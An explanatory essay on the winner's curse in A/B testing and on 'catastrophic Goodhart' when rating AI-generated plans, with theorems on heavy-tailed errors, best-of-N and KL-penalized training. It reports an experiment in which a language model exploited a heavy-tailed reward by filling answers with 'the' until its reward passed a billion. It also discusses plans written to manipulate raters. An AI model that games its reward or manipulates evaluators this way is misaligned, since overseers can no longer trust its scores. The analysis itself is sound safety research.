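This is Tweedie's formula, which the statistician Herbert Robbins first reported in 1956, according to Bradley Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). It doesn't contain g, so a company can apply it knowing only the size of its errors and the distribution of its measured effects. The correction is larger where that distribution falls more steeply, because many more of the results there have reached u through good luck than through bad luck.

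When s = 1 and true effects follow a standard normal distribution, measured effects are normal with variance 2. The slope of log f is then −u/2, so a measured effect of 10 shrinks to 5. If true effects instead follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, f falls roughly as u⁻⁴ at high values, so the slope is about −4/u and the 10 shrinks only to about 9.6. The Student-t distribution's larger variance of 3 explains only part of the difference, since a normal prior with the same variance would shrink the 10 to 7.5. Under the Student-t prior, a measured effect of 2 still shrinks to about 1.2.

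When true effects and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, about half of a score of 10 is usually error. Under the Student-t prior, a true effect of 5 is about 14 times as common as one of 10, but it produces a score of 10 only with an error of 5, which is about 270,000 times rarer than an error near zero. Almost every score of 10 therefore comes from a true effect close to 10.

The correction, roughly 4/u for a score of u, shrinks as the score rises, so the highest-scoring test is the most trustworthy. The best of 1,000 such tests will overstate its true effect by about 0.35 on average, compared with about 2.3 if true effects were standard normal. When effects are heavy-tailed and errors are light-tailed, a longer search keeps finding larger true effects but hardly any larger errors. Picking the highest score therefore gets nearly the best option, and that score is close to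 the option's true effect.

The Bing estimates show the same pattern. A typical Bing test has a standard error of 0.0224%. The table compares the prior fitted to Bing with a normal prior that matches the average and spread of the data. In the middle column, the first two rows come from Azevedo and colleagues' overview, and the last comes from Tweedie's formula.

| Measured gain | Expected true gain, heavy-tailed prior | Expected true gain, normal prior |
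|---|---|---|
| 0.054% (2.4 standard errors) | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 0.081% (3.6 standard errors) | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 0.15% (6.7 standard errors) | 0.14% | 0.06% |

A company using the normal prior would treat too much of the small gains as real, and less than half of the largest. The choice of prior also affects which changes are worth launching. If launching costs nothing, Azevedo and colleagues calculate that Bing should launch any change with a measured gain of at least 0.47 standard errors, far below the usual cut-off of 1.96. If launching costs the equivalent of a 0.01% gain, the threshold rises to 2.39.

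Tweedie's formula is hardest to apply at the extremes, where there are few past tests and so the slope of f is hard to estimate. In practice, companies assume a shape for the tail. Datadog, a software company, defaults to a normal prior with a standard deviation of 5%, but Pananos (2026), in *Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing*, reports lifts of around 20% too often for that prior, some with fairly small standard errors. Pananos proposes a mixture of several normal priors, some narrow and some wide. Small results then shrink a lot because they probably come from the narrow priors, while large results shrink little because they probably come from the wide ones.

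### Many small tests or a few large ones

Heavy tails also change how precise a test needs to be. Suppose a test has n users and a standard error of σ/√n, and the company launches only ideas that measure at least 5 standard errors above zero. It will catch nearly every idea whose true effect exceeds 7 standard errors. If the density of true effects falls as v^−(α+1), the value of those ideas is proportional to

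∫ v · v^−(α+1) dv, from 7σ/√n upward,

which is proportional to n^((α−1)/2). This is a heuristic from Azevedo and colleagues' draft, which also proves a more careful version for small tests. An additional user is worth an amount proportional to n^((α−3)/2), so everything depends on whether α is above or below 3. Above 3, the first users add almost nothing, because a small test is too noisy to change anyone's mind, and a company short of users should run a few large tests. Below 3, the first users are the most valuable, because even a noisy test will detect the outliers that matter most. With α = 1.3, doubling the size of a small test raises its value by only about 11%, while running a second test of the original size doubles the total.

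For Bing, the draft estimated that a test with 1 million users would be worth 75% as much as one with 20 million. The later version quoted in *The inequality of A/B testing* estimated that testing 20% more ideas on the same total number of users would raise productivity by 17.05%. This assumes that the extra ideas are as good as those Bing already tests. As some preliminary support for this assumption, the draft reports that in one area of Bing, about 20% of the ideas engineers developed failed an earlier screening, and the screening scores did little to predict how ideas performed in A/B tests.

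### Adding up the winners

The small winners still lead a company to overestimate the total gain from its launches. Suppose it tests 1,000 useless changes and launches those with measured effects more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. About 25 will pass, with an average measured effect of 2.3 standard errors, so the company will calculate a total gain of 58 standard errors when the true gain is zero. *The inequality of A/B testing* describes a typical conversation in which a team says its 23 launches raised sales conversion by 28%, and an executive asks why conversion is slightly lower than last year.

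Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, addressed this problem at Airbnb by estimating the bias in the total effect of launched features, so that the company can subtract it from the sum. With normal errors, the bias has a simple form. A change with true effect V, standard error s and launch threshold c adds, on average,

s · φ((c − V)/s)

to the overstatement, where φ is the standard normal density. The sum runs over every change tested, including those that failed, since each had some chance of a lucky launch. A change whose true effect is right at the threshold adds 0.4 standard errors. One whose true effect is four standard errors above it adds almost nothing, because the company would have launched it anyway. The difficulty is that V is unknown. Substituting the measured effect for V gives a rough answer: for useless changes and a threshold of 1.96, the correction averages 0.11 standard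 errors per test, nearly twice the actual bias of 0.06.

Another solution is to shrink each estimated effect before adding them up. A 2024 Amazon paper, *Overcoming the winner's curse*, shows that uncorrected sums can lead a company to give too many resources to the wrong product groups, and that sums of shrunken estimates avoid this if the prior is correct. Gelman gave similar advice in *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner's curse”*, when a reader asked about Airbnb's method. But the Amazon proof uses a normal prior. If the true effects are as heavy-tailed as Bing's, shrinking with a normal prior will underestimate the few launches that account for most of the gain.

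### When the largest effect is a fault

People who run A/B tests tend to distrust their most extreme results. In training slides from Microsoft's experimentation team, Dmitriev (2016) teaches Twyman's law, the rule that any figure that looks unusual or interesting is probably wrong. This seems to contradict the mathematics above.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as extreme. In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) examined a published claim that rounding the corners of web elements raised click-through rates by 55%. They repeated the test on three websites, each with about 2 million users or more, and measured gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. The original test had only 919 visits, so its 55% estimate was only two standard errors from zero, and a heavy-tailed prior would have shrunk it severely toward zero.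 Results are trustworthy when they are many standard errors from zero, whatever their size as percentages.

U can also contain a second, more serious error, caused by faulty logging or faulty assignment of users to groups. When the Wikimedia Foundation tested rounded corners on a donation box, it measured a change of −15%, which its staff found implausible. Kohavi and colleagues recount that the treatment group's share of the data should have been 50% throughout, but a bug had made it fluctuate between 50% and 100%. A bug like this produces a fixed error, so adding users or repeating the test with the same software would not have removed it.

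The effects that faults produce can also have heavy tails. Suppose one test in 1,000 has a true effect above 10 standard errors, and faults produce a result that large in three tests in 1,000. Faults then account for three quarters of these results. If the chance of a true effect above x falls as 1/x³ and the chance of a fault producing an effect above x falls as 1/x, faults account for 12 in 13 results above 20 standard errors. The largest measured effect is then the least trustworthy, even though the sampling error is still normal.

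This also weakens the evidence from Bing. As Azevedo and colleagues point out, a few faulty experiments could make normally distributed effects look heavy-tailed. They removed every experiment that showed signs of a problem, such as groups of the wrong size, but they may have missed some faulty ones.

The best checks do not depend on the measured effect. A company can count the users in each group, as Azevedo and colleagues did, or run an A/A test, in which both groups see the same version, so any difference beyond chance reveals a fault. It should not discard results just because they look too good. In 2012 a Microsoft employee proposed a new way of displaying ad headlines on Bing, and managers gave the idea low priority. When Bing tested it, revenue rose 12%, which set off an alert that usually indicates a bug. *Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests* (Kohavi and Thomke,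 2017) reports that the gain was real.

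## Picking the best-rated plan when rating errors have heavy tails

At Bing, the true effects had heavy tails and the sampling errors were close to normal, so the highest scores were the most trustworthy. If the errors have the heavier tails, a long search mostly finds large errors. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa (2023) illustrate this with research plans in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*. Suppose an AI system that nobody trusts generates a huge number of plans for making AI safe, and people rate every plan and adopt the one with the highest rating. Alignment researchers disagree about how well this would work because they disagree about how much easier it is to judge a good plan than to write one. In Thomas and Kwa's model, a plan's rating U is its true quality V plus an error X, which averages zero and is independent of V. How well the method works in this model depends on the tails of V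 and X.

### How quality and error share a high rating

A rating of t can come from any combination of quality V and error X on the line V + X = t. Plotting V against X, with contours of equal probability density, shows which combinations are likely. If V and X are both standard normal, the density is proportional to exp(−(v² + x²)/2), so the contours are circles around the origin. The densest point on the line is the one closest to the origin, V = X = t/2. For a rating of 10, a plan of quality 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as an average plan with an error of 10. A high rating is therefore likely to be about half quality and half error, as the normal shrinkage formula implies.

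Now suppose both densities fall only as exp(−√|v|) and exp(−√|x|), so both tails are heavy. The contours of the joint density curve inward between the axes, like a four-pointed star, and the density along the line V + X = t is highest near the tips. For a rating of 100, the density is proportional to exp(−2√50) if value and error are each 50, and to exp(−√100), about 60 times higher, if one is 100 and the other is 0. A plan rated 100 is probably either excellent with an ordinary error or ordinary with an enormous error, and the two are equally likely.

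Even slightly larger errors are then enough to make error the more likely cause of a high rating. If the errors are twice as large, an ordinary plan with an error of 100 becomes about 19 times as likely as a plan of quality 100 with no error. At a rating of 1,000, the ratio is about 10,000. As ratings rise, nearly all of the top-rated plans are ordinary ones that the raters badly overestimated, and these plans' average quality falls to the average for all plans. Thomas and Kwa call this "catastrophic Goodhart", because picking the top-rated plan is then no better than picking one at random.

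For tails that fall as exp(−|x|^c), the contours bulge outward if c is above 1 and curve inward if c is below 1. At c = 1, the exponential case, they are straight-sided diamonds.

### What very high ratings reveal

Thomas and Kwa proved two theorems about selection by a rising threshold in a sequel, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), and published them again with a third author as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The theorem about heavy-tailed errors makes these assumptions:

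- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, meaning that for two independent errors X₁ and X₂, the ratio P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows. When the sum of two such errors is huge, one of them almost always accounts for it. Power laws, lognormal distributions and tails like exp(−x^c) with c below 1 all qualify.
- V has a tail lighter than X's by more than a factor of t. Precisely, t^p · P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero for some p above 1.

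Under these assumptions, E[V | U ≥ t] approaches E[V] as t grows.

To see why, note that a plan of quality v reaches the threshold if its error is at least t − v. If f is the density of V, then

E[V | U ≥ t] = ∫ v f(v) Q(v) dv / ∫ f(v) Q(v) dv, where Q(v) = P(X > t − v)/P(X > t).

If Q were 1 everywhere, this would equal E[V]. The proof splits the possible values of v into four ranges, using a distance h that grows slowly with t. Between −h and h, Q is close to 1, because a heavy tail is so flat that an error above t − v is almost as likely as one above t. Below −h, there are too few plans to matter. Between h and t − h, a plan needs both high quality and a large error to be rated above t, which is much rarer than a single huge error. Above t − h, quality alone brings the rating close to t or past it, but the last assumption makes such plans too rare to affect the average.

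That assumption is stricter than it may seem. Suppose P(V > t) falls as t^−a and P(X > t) as t^−3. Among plans rated above t, a fraction of about t^(3−a) then have quality above t, and the average quality of these plans is t · a/(a − 1). If a is 5, these high-quality plans add about 1.25/t to the average quality of the selected plans, which vanishes as t grows. If a is 4, they add about 4/3 at every high threshold. If a is 3.5, they add about 1.4√t, which grows without limit because their average quality rises faster than their share falls. This happens even though the errors have the heavier tail and almost every top-rated plan is rated that highly because of error.

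Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-N selection for N up to 65,536. They gave V a standard deviation of 2 and most of the error distributions a standard deviation of 1, so most of the variation in ratings came from quality. With normal errors, the winner's quality kept rising as N grew. In five of the six cases with Student-t or lognormal errors, it peaked at an N of about 100 to 1,000 and then declined. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, selection never improved quality noticeably.

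The decline stops at the average of all plans, because independence prevents the selected plans from being worse than random ones. Fix the error at some value x. The rating then reaches t if V is at least t − x, and removing all plans below a cut-off can't lower the average of the rest, so

E[V | V ≥ t − x] ≥ E[V].

Since V is independent of X, this holds for every x, and averaging over the errors of the selected plans gives E[V | U ≥ t] ≥ E[V]. The result extends to best-of-N and to the KL-penalized optimum because both give more weight to higher ratings, and any weight that rises with the rating is equivalent to a mixture of thresholds. Without independence the guarantee fails, even if the raters are unbiased at every level of quality.

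The theorem about thin-tailed errors also assumes that V and X are independent. It requires P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) to go to zero as t increases, which makes the tail of X thinner than any exponential, as a normal tail is. V must have a finite mean and no upper bound, but its tail can have any shape. Under these conditions, E[V | U > t] grows without limit as t increases.

For the proof, pick any quality c. A plan worse than c needs an error above t − c to pass the threshold, while a plan better than c + 1 can pass with any error above t − c − 1. Hence

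P(V < c | U > t) / P(V > c + 1 | U > t) ≤ [P(X > t − c) / P(X > t − c − 1)] / P(V > c + 1).

The right-hand side goes to zero as t grows, so almost none of the selected plans are worse than c when t is large. The few that are can't lower the average much, because selecting by rating favours the better ones among them. The average therefore ends up above c, however large c is.

This growth may be too slow to be useful. If quality and error are normally distributed with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, the top-rated of a million plans is on average only half a standard deviation of quality better than a random plan, while the best plan is 4.9 standard deviations better.

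### Exponential errors and plans of limited value

Exponential tails fall between the two theorems. Suppose the errors follow a Laplace distribution with scale b, so their density is proportional to exp(−|x|/b). Then P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) equals e^(−1/b) at high t, so it approaches neither 0 nor the limit of 1 that a subexponential tail requires. A plan of quality v passes a high threshold t with probability proportional to e^(v/b). Selection therefore multiplies the relative frequency of each quality by that factor, and raising the threshold further barely changes the distribution of quality among the selected plans.

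If V is standard normal, this reweighting raises its average from 0 to 1/b. With b = 1, the top-rated plans average one standard deviation better than random ones, no matter how long the search runs, even though V has no upper bound. If V has an exponential tail at least as heavy as the error's, the reweighted average is infinite, and the quality of the selected plans grows without limit as the search continues.

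Real plans probably have limited value, and Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a theorem for that case. They assume that V lies between a minimum and a maximum, with some probability of coming arbitrarily close to the maximum. X is independent of V and has a positive density p whose logarithm is reasonably smooth. Let ψ(x) be the rate at which log p falls at x, and let λ be the limit of ψ(x) as x grows. Among plans rated u, the weight of quality v relative to its original frequency is

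p(u − v)/p(u) = exp(∫ ψ(x) dx, from u − v to u).

If λ is finite, ψ is close to λ throughout this range at high ratings, so the weight approaches e^(λv) and

E[V | U = u] → E[V e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)].

The value of λ decides the outcome:

| Error | λ | Expected value at very high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | infinite | The best possible value |
| Laplace with scale b | 1/b | A plateau between the average and the best |
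| Heavy-tailed, such as Student-t or lognormal | 0 | The average of all plans |

Best-of-N has the same limits as N grows. Suppose a plan is worth 1 if it works and 0 if it fails, and 10% of plans work. With Laplace errors of scale 1, a very high rating multiplies a plan's odds of working by e, from 1:9 to about 2.7:9. The top-rated plan will therefore work only about 23% of the time, even if it is chosen from millions. The figure would approach 100% with normal errors and 10% with heavy-tailed errors.

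Gui and colleagues also identify exactly which error distributions can make expected value fall as the rating rises. If log p is concave, as it is for normal and Laplace errors, expected value never falls, whatever the distribution of V. For any other density in their class, it falls somewhere for at least one two-valued V.

When errors have heavy tails, rating a moderate number of plans can be much better than rating a large number. Suppose half of all plans work and the errors follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The best number of plans to rate is 11, and the top-rated one then works about 73% of the time. This falls to 66% with 100 plans, 58% with 1,000 and 52% with 100,000. With normal errors of the same standard deviation, the top-rated of 1,000 plans would work about 87% of the time, and rating more would still help.

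The best N depends mainly on how heavy the tail is. In the same example, the best N is 5 when the errors have 1 degree of freedom and between 22 and 24 when they have 5 degrees of freedom. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changes it. With lighter power-law tails, value may not start to fall until N is larger than anyone uses in practice. In Gui and colleagues' simulations with up to 512 candidates, value peaked and then fell when the errors had 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, but was still rising at 512 candidates when they had 30.

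Good results from short searches are therefore weak evidence about longer ones. Suppose the errors are normal except that one rating in a million has a heavy-tailed error. By Gui and colleagues' bound, this changes the expected value of the best-rated of 1,000 plans by at most 0.1% of the range of V. But as the number of plans grows, the expected value now approaches the average instead of the best possible value, because the rare heavy-tailed errors produce almost all of the most extreme ratings.

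### Why a KL penalty does not solve the problem

Instead of picking one plan, a developer can train a model to write highly rated plans under a KL penalty, hoping that staying close to the original model keeps the errors small. Kwa and colleagues prove that this fails when scores are heavy-tailed. For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high mean while its KL divergence from the original is arbitrarily small.

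The construction is simple. Choose a high score t, raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t, and scale down the probability of the rest. The scores above t average more than t, so for large t the mean rises by at least about c. The cost is

KL ≤ (c/t) · log(1/P(U > t)).

With a heavy tail, log(1/P(U > t)) grows more slowly than t, so the penalty goes to zero as t rises. With an exponential or thinner tail, the logarithm grows at least in proportion to t, so the penalty in the same construction does not go to zero.

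Suppose the scores follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, so about one score in a billion exceeds 1,000. Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds 1.5 to the mean, because scores above 1,000 average about 1,500. The KL divergence is 0.001 · log(0.001/(1.1 × 10⁻⁹)) + 0.999 · log(0.999), or about 0.013 nats. Adding 1.5 to the mean of a standard normal distribution requires at least 1.1 nats. Even a normal distribution with the same standard deviation as this Student-t requires at least 0.375 nats, about 30 times as much as the Student-t. The divergence is even smaller if the extra probability is placed further out. Giving scores above a million a one-in-a-million chance also adds 1.5 to the mean, with a divergence of less than 0.00003 nats.

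A policy built this way writes the same plans as before 99.9% of the time, so their average quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V is light-tailed, its average can rise only slightly when the KL divergence is small. So if the errors make U heavy-tailed, some policies have enormous average scores but almost exactly the original average quality. This result doesn't require the errors to be independent of V.

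It also holds for language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of every complete answer scoring above t by the same factor, then work out the token probabilities that produce this new distribution of answers. The relative probabilities of answers above t stay the same, as do those of answers below t, so the KL divergence between the original and new models' complete answers equals the KL divergence between their scores.

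With heavy-tailed scores, the KL-penalized objective has no maximum at any β, since policies can make the average score arbitrarily large while keeping KL close to zero. A fixed limit on KL doesn't solve the problem either. Kwa and colleagues expect training under such a limit to sacrifice quality, because using a small amount of KL on rare, enormous errors raises the average score far more than using it on better answers. They acknowledge that low-KL policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. With a KL penalty instead of a limit, they think the score and the KL would more likely both grow, which might allow quality to improve.

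To see what training would do, Kwa and colleagues gave a small language model an artificially heavy-tailed reward. They took an existing reward model's score as the true value and added an error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL penalty during training to aim for a fixed divergence. At first the model wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual, but later its answers contained very large numbers of them and its reward exceeded a billion. This outcome is worse than the theorem's construction, which leaves nearly all answers unchanged. They note that capping the reward would have prevented it.

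### When a KL penalty does limit the error

A KL penalty works much better against thin-tailed errors. An error is sub-Gaussian with scale s if

log E[exp(k(X − E[X]))] ≤ k²s²/2 for every k,

where the averages are under the original policy π₀. A normal error with standard deviation s satisfies this exactly, and every bounded error satisfies it for some s. For any function g of the output, a standard inequality gives

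E_π[g] ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀) + log E_π₀[exp(g)].

Setting g = k(X − E_π₀[X]) and dividing by k shows that the average error can rise by at most KL/k + ks²/2. This is smallest when k = √(2·KL)/s, so

E_π[X] − E_π₀[X] ≤ s√(2·KL).

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves this bound for the reward itself and notes that no training algorithm can exceed it. Developers can apply it to the error to check whether quality has really improved. If s is 1 and training has moved the policy by 8 nats, errors can account for at most 4 points of any rise in the average score. If the score has risen by 5 points, true value has risen by at least 1. The check works even if the error depends on V, but the developers must know s, which describes the errors' tails as well as their typical size.

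Kwa and colleagues also state a theorem about the KL-penalized optimum with light-tailed errors. It says that if V and X are both light-tailed and V is unbounded, the average of V grows without limit as β goes to zero. The formal statement omits independence, although their discussion requires it, and the printed proof assumes the conclusion in its last step. With independence, a short proof is available. The optimum weights each output by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), so V and X remain independent and the average of V becomes

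E[V e^(V/β)] / E[e^(V/β)].

This rises toward the upper limit of V as β shrinks, whatever the errors look like.

The proof requires E[exp(U/β)] to be finite for every β. Kwa and colleagues' definition of light tails does not ensure this, because it includes exponential tails. With Laplace errors of scale b, the average of V rises as β falls toward b, but only to the plateau that threshold selection reaches. When β is b or less, no optimal policy exists, because a policy can keep raising the objective by favoring larger errors. The theorem therefore needs tails thinner than every exponential, as does the thin-tailed theorem for thresholds.

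If the errors are heavy-tailed, developers can replace the KL divergence with a stricter penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose the Rényi divergence, which at order 2 is

D = log E[π(y)/π₀(y)], with y drawn from π.

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while D averages the ratio itself, so D increases far more when a rare output becomes much more likely. In the example of scores above 1,000, the ratio is about 900,000, and D is 6.8 nats while KL is only 0.013. Moving the extra probability to scores above a million raises D to 13.7 nats.

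If the errors have standard deviation s, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the rise in the average error to s√(e^D − 1). Zhang and colleagues prove sharper bounds for tails that fall as exp(−x^θ), including heavy ones with θ below 1, but not for power laws. In their experiments, Rényi penalties kept the measured reward more closely in line with the true reward than KL penalties did. However, limiting the average error does not by itself make the plans better.

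### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem also depends on the tail of the error. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, they consider options that score above a threshold. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation between the measure and the goal among these options goes to zero as the threshold rises, and strong if the average of the goal falls. Maier, Maier and David (2025) summarize the pattern in *Take Goodhart Seriously*: as the error's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's, optimization goes from useful to useless and then to harmful.

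But a vanishing correlation is not a reliable sign of trouble. If V and X are both standard normal, the correlation between V and U among options scoring above t is about √2/t, or 0.14 when t is 10. It is low because scores above a high threshold are bunched together, while the true values behind them still vary. Those options still have an average V of about 5, and a higher threshold would raise it further. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* therefore calls this case "benign". It uses "weak" when the average of V stays below some level short of its maximum, and "strong" when V falls to its minimum.

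Independent heavy-tailed errors cause weak failure in this revised sense, because the selected plans are never worse than average. The failure can still be strong in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's sense, because the value of the selected plans may rise at first and then fall back.

Maier and colleagues add that in the strong case the goal can fall without limit. They consider strong failure a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since any measure leaves out much of what people want. They call for a limit on optimization because nobody can tell in advance where the harm begins. Heavy tails alone, however, do not lead to strong failure. If errors are independent of true value, the worst outcome is no better than a random plan, so strong failure also requires errors that tend to be large when true value is low.

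### Making large rating errors rarer

Thomas and Kwa conclude that people who rely on evaluating plans should try to make the rating errors light-tailed, because they don't know how heavy the tail of quality is. Kwa and colleagues suggest a bounded reward as one way to prevent catastrophic Goodhart. But compressing the ratings into a scale from 0 to 10 does not help best-of-N because, as Gui and colleagues point out, best-of-N depends only on the ranking, which compression leaves unchanged.

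A ceiling on ratings helps because all plans that reach it tie, and the chooser picks among them at random. In the example where half of all plans work and errors have 3 degrees of freedom, about 71% of the plans that reach a ceiling of 3 work. Rating more plans no longer reduces that figure. But a ceiling also hides extraordinary plans. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program with capped rewards, which would have no reason to take huge gains or losses into account.

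Several raters could also score each plan. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* suggests combining several measures of the same goal. Taking the median of the scores limits extreme errors much better than averaging them. Suppose five raters make independent errors, and each error has a chance of x⁻³ of exceeding a large x. The average of their errors exceeds x with a chance of about x⁻³/25, so extreme errors are rarer than with one rater, but the tail is just as heavy. The median exceeds x only if at least three raters overrate the plan by more than x, which has a chance of about 10x⁻⁹. For errors above 10, that is one in 100 million, compared with one in 25,000 for the average. The median's tail is still a power law, but its errors dominate only after a much longer search. Neither method removes a fixed error that all the raters share.

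The assumption that error is independent of quality is more doubtful. Thomas and Kwa expect ambitious plans to vary more in quality and to be harder to evaluate, although some very good plans, such as those with formal proofs, might be easier to check. A reviewer of their essay objects that independent noise is the wrong model for the failures people worry about most. An expert usually judges an ordinary proposal well, but a proposal written to manipulate the expert may earn a high rating because it is bad.

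## A rater who is right on average but erratic about bad plans

If rating errors are independent of a plan's quality, the top-rated plan cannot be worse than a random one. This is not guaranteed if the errors are only unbiased, because errors that average zero at every level of quality can still vary more at some levels than at others. If raters are more erratic about bad plans than about good ones, the top-rated plan can be worse than a random one, even if every error is normally distributed.

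### How bad plans reach the top

Suppose that plan quality V is standard normal and that raters judge plans exactly, except those of quality between −2 and −1. Ratings of these plans have a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4, perhaps because the plans have a subtle flaw that some raters miss and others exaggerate.

By ordinary standards, these raters are excellent. They are unbiased at every level of quality and exactly right about 86% of plans. Their ratings correlate with quality at 0.80, and they put a random pair of plans in the right order about 94% of the time. The table shows the results of choosing at random among plans rated above a threshold t.

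| t | Plans rated above t | Share of these with quality between −2 and −1 | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 9% | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1 in 34 | 22% | 1.57 |
| 3 | 1 in 300 | 60% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1 in 1,800 | 94% | −0.97 |
| 5 | 1 in 9,500 | 99.7% | −1.26 |
| 10 | 1 in 900 million | 100% | −1.22 |

A random plan has an average quality of 0, so a threshold of 4 already does much worse than no selection. Best-of-N also becomes worse than no selection when N is large. The top-rated of 100 plans has an average quality of about 1.3, the top-rated of 1,000 about −0.1, and the top-rated of 10,000 about −1.2.

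A good plan gets a rating of 4 only if its quality is 4, which is four standard deviations above average. A plan of quality −1 needs an error of 5 to get the same rating, which is only 2.5 standard deviations of the error. As the threshold t rises, excellent plans become rare much faster than large errors do, until almost every plan above the threshold is bad. At still higher thresholds, the average quality of the plans that pass rises back toward −1, because the least bad of the erratically rated plans need the smallest errors to pass.

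The raters' accuracy about good plans is part of the problem. If they made errors with variance 4 on every plan, the plans rated above 4 would have an average quality of about 0.98. Removing the errors from 86% of plans lowers the average to −0.97, because errors can then lift only bad plans above 4.

Someone who knew how the raters behave could still use the ratings, but would choose a plan rated near 2.4 instead of the highest-rated one. The expected quality of a plan peaks at about 1.76 near that rating and is −0.5 for a rating of 4. Shrinkage preserves the ranking when all errors have the same normal distribution, but here it reverses the ranking of the top plans.

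### The published example

Kwa and colleagues give a similar example in a footnote to show that their theorem about light-tailed errors requires the errors to be independent of quality, not just unbiased. Quality is again standard normal. The errors again have variance 4 for plans of quality between −1 and 1, but all other plans are rated exactly. According to the footnote, the average quality of plans rated above a threshold approaches 0 as the threshold rises.

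The average quality of the selected plans approaches 1 as the threshold t rises. At a high threshold, a plan of quality 1 is about exp((2t − 1)/8) times as likely to pass as a plan of quality 0, because it needs a slightly smaller error. That factor grows without limit, so it eventually outweighs the greater number of plans near 0, and the selected plans concentrate near the upper edge of the interval. Average quality rises slowly, from 0.32 at t = 4 to 0.57 at t = 10, 0.77 at t = 20 and 0.96 at t = 100.

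The correction does not affect the footnote's point. With independent errors of variance 4, average quality would grow without limit as the threshold t rises, but here it never gets far above 1 at high thresholds. Making the rater erratic about bad plans instead of those in the middle of the range is enough to make the result harmful, not just disappointing.

### Quality that falls without limit

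The selected plans can also get worse forever. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs such a case for any distribution of quality that has a finite mean and no lower bound. The rater scores good plans exactly but makes errors on bad plans that are equally likely to be positive or negative, and the size of these errors grows fast enough as quality falls to cause the decline.

For example, let V have the density ½e^(−|v|), and let a plan of negative quality v get an error of plus or minus |v| + v². If the error is positive, the plan's rating is v², so a plan of quality −10 gets a rating of 100. A plan can pass a positive threshold t in two ways:

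- Its quality is at least t. This has probability ½e^(−t), and such plans have an average quality of t + 1.
- Its quality is −√t or lower and its error is positive. This has probability ¼e^(−√t), and such plans have an average quality of −(√t + 1).

The second probability falls far more slowly, so bad plans soon dominate. The average quality of the selected plans is 0.67 at t = 1, −1.3 at t = 4, −3.9 at t = 9 and −11 at t = 100.

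The errors in this example become enormous for terrible plans, but limiting their variance would not help. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* leaves that case as an exercise, which a small change to the example solves. If f = |v| + v², and the error is f with probability 1/(1 + f²) and −1/f otherwise, then the error has mean 0 and variance 1 for every bad plan. The chance that a bad plan passes falls to roughly e^(−√t)/(2t²), which is still far greater than ½e^(−t) when t is large. Plans rated above 100 still average between −11 and −10 in quality.

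The failure doesn't depend on heavy tails either, although the errors in both versions have them. Suppose quality V is standard normal, good plans get exact ratings, and a plan of negative quality v gets a normal error with standard deviation |v|. The overall distribution of errors is then light-tailed, since the probability of a large error falls roughly exponentially with its size. Yet the average quality of plans rated above a high threshold t is about −√t.

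### Why the spread of the error decides

Gui and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which they call "scale beats shift". The result assumes that true value is bounded and that the error at true value v is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ(v). If σ is continuous and is largest at a single value, the expected true value of an option with score s approaches that value as s grows. The expected true value of the option chosen by best-of-N also approaches it as N grows. If the raters are most erratic about options worse than average, a long enough search will therefore do worse than a random choice.

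The reason is visible in the logarithm of the probability density of a score s at value v. Apart from a constant, it is

−(s − v)²/(2σ²) − log σ = −s²/(2σ²) + vs/σ² − v²/(2σ²) − log σ.

The true value v affects this mainly through the term vs/σ², which is proportional to s, while the spread σ affects it through −s²/(2σ²), which is proportional to s². At high enough scores the s² term always outweighs the term in s, so the most likely source of the score is the value with the largest spread. If the spread is the same at every value, the s² terms cancel and the term in s favours high values, which is why independent normal errors lead to the best options. In the two examples with an erratic interval, every value in the interval has the same spread, so the term in s makes the upper edge the most likely source within it.

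How soon this matters depends on how much the spread of errors differs between good and bad plans. Suppose good plans are worth 1 and have errors with standard deviation 1, while equally common bad plans are worth 0. If the bad plans' errors have a standard deviation of 2, any plan rated above 2.85 is more likely to be bad than good. If their standard deviation is 1.1, that threshold rises to 11.1, which a good plan reaches only with an error of about ten standard deviations. No practical search would find a rating that high, so slightly more erratic ratings of bad plans do no harm.

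If a rater's errors are proportional to the size of the effects being judged, their spread can easily differ greatly from plan to plan. A rater who tends to misjudge a plan's effects by 30% makes small errors about plans that do little and large errors about plans that do great good or great harm. Gui and colleagues point out that with such errors, best-of-N eventually selects the most harmful plan if the greatest possible harm exceeds the greatest possible benefit.

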